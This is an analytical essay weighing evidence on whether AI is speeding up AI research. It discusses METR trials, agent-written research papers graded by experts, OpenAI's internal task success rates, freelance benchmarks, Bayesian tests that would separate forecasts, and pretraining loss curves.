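METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a longer replication that was then under way. Results published in February 2026 suggested a modest speedup. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so either result could be due to chance.

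The follow-up was harder to interpret because some developers refused to join a study that required them to do part of their work without AI, and many who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, and METR concluded that the true speedup was likely larger than its estimate. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. The refusals show how much developers like AI, but not necessarily that it speeds them up, because the first trial had already shown that people can like a tool that slows them down.

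### Research that the original authors graded

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test so far of AI on work that no program can grade. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for analyzing tables have changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, rented chips for experiments and access to the web. The human researchers then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

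The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale. One of them, Viet Nguyen, complained that the agent had tested a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Yet the agents did all the engineering the research needed, including repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

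The two agents lacked judgment about when to persist. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both started with their most ambitious idea, dropped it after a small, inconclusive test, and ended up with a weaker one. They also left more than half of their model budgets unspent, even though their papers fell short of their own standard.

Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the grades that reinforcement learning needs, which would weaken the skeptics' claim that AI can't be trained to do research the way it is trained to do mathematics. But both papers deserved to fail, so they can't show whether the reviewer recognized bad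 research or would have rejected any paper.

The study is small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had themselves answered the same questions in their own way. The study's authors include Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already taken a side in the wider dispute, although staff at the UK's AI Security Institute also took part. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffolding produced nearly all the same failures, so the result probably isn't specific to one model. Narayanan, Kapoor and their coauthors also say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known measure. If Patel is right that improving known measures is enough, agents could speed up AI development a great deal while failing this test.

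### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of how well agents do on tasks that researchers actually give them. In March 2026, its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, about half the October rate. But their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of task | Estimated success rate |
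|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing software that runs models for users | 25% |

These figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian outlet ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 29% figure fits poorly with Patel's expectation that automated engineers will produce enormous numbers of training environments. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

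In September, OpenAI said it had built a "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a month later, its agents still failed to complete about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both can be true, because a system that sometimes completes a task may be far from doing it reliably.

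Naam's argument centers on reliability. He estimates an 80%-success horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates that convert capability scores into METR's horizons are 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google. Part of the gap comes from the human completion times, because an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Even after allowing for a tenfold difference, the benchmark estimates are three to four times as high as his.

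Whether the real horizon is also growing much more slowly than the benchmarks predict, as Naam claims, seems to depend on the reading. A curve like METR's, drawn through only OpenAI's two success rates for each month and treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives these rough horizons:

| Reading | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

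The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it is based on, though the October figure happens to match Naam's. By these figures, agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. Naam can fairly say that people can't leave such an agent unsupervised. Someone who expects rapid progress can reply that a failed 20-minute task does little harm if a researcher notices and reruns it.

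Some failures have causes other than the agent's ability. If 15% of requests were too vague for anyone to complete, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts for impossible requests and faulty tools, and says his conclusions hardly change. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rates understate the models' progress.

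### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work far from AI research. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

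When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. That is an increase from six projects to about 39. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates the highest score to July 2026.

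This test is harsher than many others because an agent gets no credit for doing nine tenths of a project well. But it is lenient in another way. Brand and Burnham (2026) observe in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. A freelance architect, for example, also has to find clients, work out what they want and adapt when they change their minds.

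### Whether realistic tests catch up

People who expect rapid progress reply that scores on realistic tests start low and then rise like scores on other tests, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. The repeated measurements can be used to test this, but percentages are hard to compare because they can't exceed 100%. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, have no upper limit. A score of 2.5% is one success for every 39 failures, and 16.1% is one for about every five, so the odds have risen more than sevenfold.

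| Test | Change | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 4.4 months |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% to 46% in seven months | 4.6 months |
| OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% to 35% in seven months | 3.8 months |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months | 3.1 months |

The first row assumes that newer models have success curves as steep as GPT-5's, and each of the other rows is based on two measurements, so small differences between the rows mean nothing. But the realistic tests have clearly been improving at about the same pace as METR's cleaner one. If the odds on the freelance projects kept doubling at the same rate, agents would complete half of them by about February 2027 and 80% by September 2027, though the remaining projects may be harder in ways this extrapolation doesn't account for.

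In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks from American occupations. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out much of what makes a job difficult.

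This is a good answer to anyone who treats a low score as a permanent limit, but a weaker one to the skeptics' strongest argument. OpenAI's tasks and the freelance projects still begin with a request for something specific. Nobody has yet published repeated measurements of whether agents are getting better at choosing a research direction or recognizing that an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues plan to rerun their test on more papers, with models including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

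## Observations that would tell the two views apart

If Kirgis and colleagues rerun their test and the newer models' papers get better grades, that will help settle the dispute only if the two sides had expected different grades. A useful observation is one that is likely under one view and unlikely under the other. Both sides also have to state their predictions before anyone knows the result, because afterward either can easily decide that it had expected the result all along.

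Suppose someone gives even odds to the fast view and the skeptical view. The fast view gives some event a 60% chance, and the skeptical view gives it 10%. If the event happens, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) puts the chance that the fast view is right at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

If the event doesn't happen, the chance falls to about 31%. By contrast, suppose the fast view gives models a 95% chance of saturating a benchmark and the skeptical view gives them 90%. Saturation would raise the probability of the fast view from 50% to just over 51%. People can therefore see models saturate one test after another and reasonably not change their minds.

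Even a strong result leaves people disagreeing if they started far apart. After the 60%-versus-10% event, someone who had given the fast view a 10% chance would raise that to 40%, and someone who had given it 90% would rise to 98%. A second event of the same kind would bring the first person to 80%, but only if it was independent of the first event. If two tests both rely on Anthropic's internal scores, the second adds much less evidence than the first.

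### What both sides already expect

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. At a two-day workshop that July, some of them had looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

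Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on ARC-AGI-3. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do the underlying job. The *AI 2027* group also sees a gap between benchmark scores and job performance but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence.

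They also agreed that it wouldn't be very surprising if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. It might, for example, book a flight to London by accident, which a human travel agent wouldn't do. A mistake like that in 2028 therefore wouldn't be evidence against *AI 2027*. The *AI 2027* group thinks someone will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. This test will therefore start to distinguish the two views around 2030.

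Both sides expected strong AGI, which could do virtually everything top humans can do, to arrive probably no earlier than 2029. Until then, they expected that automating part of AI research would leave a bottleneck somewhere else, and that progress would accelerate "but not dramatically so." METR's finding a year later fits badly with that. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also fit badly with their prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, unless "independently" excludes problems that people chose. Both sides made these predictions, so neither can use the errors as evidence against the other.

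The joint statement doesn't list results that would change either side's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest when they concede that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They think building such a system would require a feedback loop with the real world, so one built in a laboratory without that feedback would refute their view especially clearly. Narayanan had also given a more modest test in an interview, saying that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment.

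Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen named no result that would make them give up the fast view, but they reported that their median dates for strong AGI had moved two to four years later since April 2025, to 2030, 2035 and 2033. A reader asked them what they would conclude if AI did 60–70% of AI research tasks by 2027 but people still had to supply creative hypotheses and direction. The question is useful because many skeptics expect roughly that outcome, while the fast view expects it to last only briefly.

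### A test for each link

If AI automates AI research, that doesn't disprove the view of a skeptic who doubts only that the economy will change quickly, so each step in the argument needs its own test. In the table, "stated" marks a threshold that a participant in the debate has published, and "suggested" marks a proposal that neither side has endorsed. The predictions beside each suggested proposal are inferred from each side's general position.

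| Link | Measure | Fast view | Skeptical view | Threshold and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates research | Unaided success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks | Agents become reliable as a SAR approaches | Agents improve but still need supervision | 80% by December 2027 (suggested) |
| Progress speeds up | AI-attributable acceleration | It keeps rising through 2027 | It levels off near 2 or falls back | 3 times by December 2027 (suggested) |
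| Progress speeds up | Research output per unit of experiment compute, compared with the old trend | It more than doubles | It rises only a little | 2 times by December 2027 (suggested) |
| AI excels in every field | Decisions whose results take a year or more | AI clearly beats expert teams | AI has no clear advantage | AI does better in 60% of 200 paired decisions by December 2028 (suggested) |
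| AI excels in every field | Remote jobs that AI can do from start to finish | A 35–65% chance of reaching the threshold | People outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | 95% of American remote jobs before 2028 (stated by the AI Futures Project) |
| The economy is transformed | Growth in American output per hour | It rises far above past rates | It stays near 2% a year | An average of 4% a year over 2028–2030 (suggested) |

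Nobody can observe the SAR directly, because no company will dismiss its researchers to find out whether it could manage without them, so long research tasks serve as a proxy. OpenAI's two readings from 2026 imply that its agents will reach 80% success on these tasks around September 2027 if the odds of success keep doubling every 3.8 months, but not until the 2030s if the 80% time horizon keeps growing as slowly as it did between March and October. Naam's emphasis on reliability implies something like the later date, so this test separates his view from the fast view well. It would work better if OpenAI gave each new model the same secret set of past requests, since its staff may otherwise change which tasks they delegate.

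The acceleration threshold is 3 because a weak feedback loop could also produce a pace of 2. If the loop were as strong as Anthropic employees' spring reports implied, the pace of software progress would level off at about 2.3 times what it would be without the loop. But the two sides would have to agree on the calculation beforehand, because otherwise either could choose a method in 2027 that gave the answer it wanted. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

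Output per unit of experiment compute would help to show why progress has accelerated. In Greenblatt's model, research on algorithms runs at a pace of $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labor uplift and $C$ is experiment compute relative to its old trend. Dividing by $C$ gives

$$\left(\frac{L}{C}\right)^{0.55}$$

METR's overall acceleration of 1.9 can result from an uplift of 4.7 with compute on trend or an uplift of 2.7 with twice the compute. The first gives 2.3 times the old output per unit of compute, and the second gives only 1.2 times. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, and says that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish. If so, output per unit of compute could start falling while AI is still getting better at research.

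In fields with slow feedback, an AI and an expert team could each decide during 2027 which early drug candidates to pursue or which products to launch. Someone who didn't know which decisions came from the AI would compare the results a year or more later. If the AI and the team were equally good, the AI would have about a 0.3% chance of doing better in at least 120 of 200 pairs of decisions. Anyone can also start testing Narayanan and Kapoor's related prediction about geopolitical forecasting now, although they gave no date for it.

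The test of remote jobs would give stronger evidence for the fast view if AI passed than against it if AI failed. Suppose the two views start out equally likely, and the fast view gives the AI Futures Project's threshold a 50% chance of being reached before 2028, while the skeptical view gives it 2%. Reaching the threshold would raise the probability of the fast view to 96%, and missing it would lower that probability to 34%, so skeptics would be wrong to treat a miss as a refutation. Few employers will hand over 95% of their jobs to AI as a test, so a practical version might put AI into a varied sample of real jobs for six months, with no more supervision than a new employee gets.

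Productivity statistics will probably be the last evidence to change, but they have the advantage that neither side produces them. They would be more informative alongside a record of when AI became capable enough to transform each field. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a plan to turn Narayanan and Kapoor's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that would detect when AI reaches such thresholds. They say that agents crossing them would test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. If output in a field jumped within a year or two of that point, it would be strong evidence against their account of slow adoption, while a delay of a decade or more would be strong evidence for it.

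### Pauses, secrecy and moving goalposts

A deliberate slowdown could prevent anyone from learning which side was right. Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR in 2027 assuming no substantial slowdown, but they are also urging companies to agree to one. In September 2026 Amodei called for a global voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. Suppose a slowdown reduces the fast view's probability of a SAR in 2027 from 70% to 10%, while the skeptical view gives 1% either way. If no SAR appears that year, someone who started at even odds between the two views should lower their probability that the fast view is right to 23% if there was no slowdown, but only to 48% if there was one.

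Shorter pauses would distort the measurements too. If a company improving at 1.9 times its old rate stopped training for two months of the year, it would appear to improve at only about 1.6 times the old rate. When it resumed, several delayed models might finish together and make progress look faster than it was. Companies could reduce both problems by publishing when each pause began and ended and which work it covered. The two sides would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a substantial slowdown. Otherwise, those who predict fast progress could use any brief pause to excuse a failed forecast.

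Unreleased models cause a different delay. Outsiders who test only public models may see an acceleration months late, or miss it if a company doesn't release its best models. Dating each model by when its training finished would help. The joint statement also calls for information about capabilities to reach the public quickly, because all its signatories think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

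Even when a company publishes its conclusions, it can leave out how uncertain they are. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares Anthropic's public statement in August that its speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2 with the private version. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

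Outside auditors are only a partial remedy while companies decide which auditors get access. Mother Jones reports that one coauthor of METR's assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since begun requiring recusal in such cases. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

A threshold fixed in advance would make secrecy less damaging. If METR and Anthropic had published the exact test before the assessment began, METR could have announced whether the company passed without revealing any confidential numbers. Readers would still have to trust METR to apply the test honestly, but they wouldn't have to rely on its judgment of ambiguous evidence they can't see.

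Self-reports need similar rigor. Redwood Research suggests that Anthropic publish the wording of its productivity surveys and how long people spent answering, and say so if it considers the surveys low-effort. It also suggests asking senior people such as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, to estimate a precisely defined labor uplift. Researchers would probably answer more carefully if they had to defend their answers than if they only had to click on an emoji.

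Both sides have left themselves room to change what would count against them. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological, and have argued that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterward. The fast forecasters can change both the date and the milestone, as Kokotajlo did when he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. Tadepalli complains that people's reactions to new evidence have been "suspiciously asymmetric". Anyone who moved toward the fast view because METR found a doubling at Anthropic should have moved back somewhat when OpenAI reported only a small increase.

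### The data that would help most

Cotra, whom Mother Jones quotes, thinks the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence." A controlled trial inside an AI company would probably contribute the most. METR's trials with open-source developers ran into trouble because many people refused to work without AI. A company could avoid much of that problem by comparing its newest internal model with the previous one. It could randomly choose which teams get the new model a month early, then have the month's results graded by people who don't know which teams had it.

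Such a trial would directly estimate how much one more step in capability adds to research, which Cunningham and colleagues couldn't measure. If the new model scored four points higher on the Epoch index, the teams would have to get about 75% more research done to meet their threshold for a loop, 15% per point. At the 5% per point that Greenblatt's formula gives for the employees' reports, the teams would get about 22% more done. A fairly small trial might distinguish between gains that far apart, provided that a month was long enough for the teams to produce results worth grading.

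Records of experiment compute would be easier to obtain, since companies presumably have them already. A monthly index with October 2025 set to 100 would show whether Tadepalli is right that experiment compute has grown faster than its old trend, while revealing little about how many chips a company owns. An auditor could check the index against the company's private records.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, already provides one valuable series. It gives the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. If the figures use natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct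 next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's score has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as the earlier rate of about 0.022 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

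This is strong evidence that one part of AI development has sped up at OpenAI, but weak evidence that AI is the cause. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. He also says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models, and that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. If progress sped up sharply again that year and most of the new methods came from AI, that would be hard to reconcile with a weak feedback loop. If progress slowed again once the benefits of those investments ran out, skeptics would have a good argument that the 2026 acceleration was temporary.

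The series has weaknesses that could mislead either side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though reasoning training made the models far more capable in that period, so a flat curve wouldn't mean AI had stopped improving. Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because the sample of held-out text is small. OpenAI also doesn't know how low the score can go. Near the minimum, progress would appear to slow even if each small drop in the score brought a large increase in ability.

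OpenAI also may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the contrast with 2026. The new tokenizer couldn't explain the fall within 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Reporting the loss per character of text would remove the problem.

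Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. Kaplan also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different data. The curves would be more useful if both companies tested their models on the same new text and published how much computing power went into training each one. Outsiders could then estimate how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more computing power.
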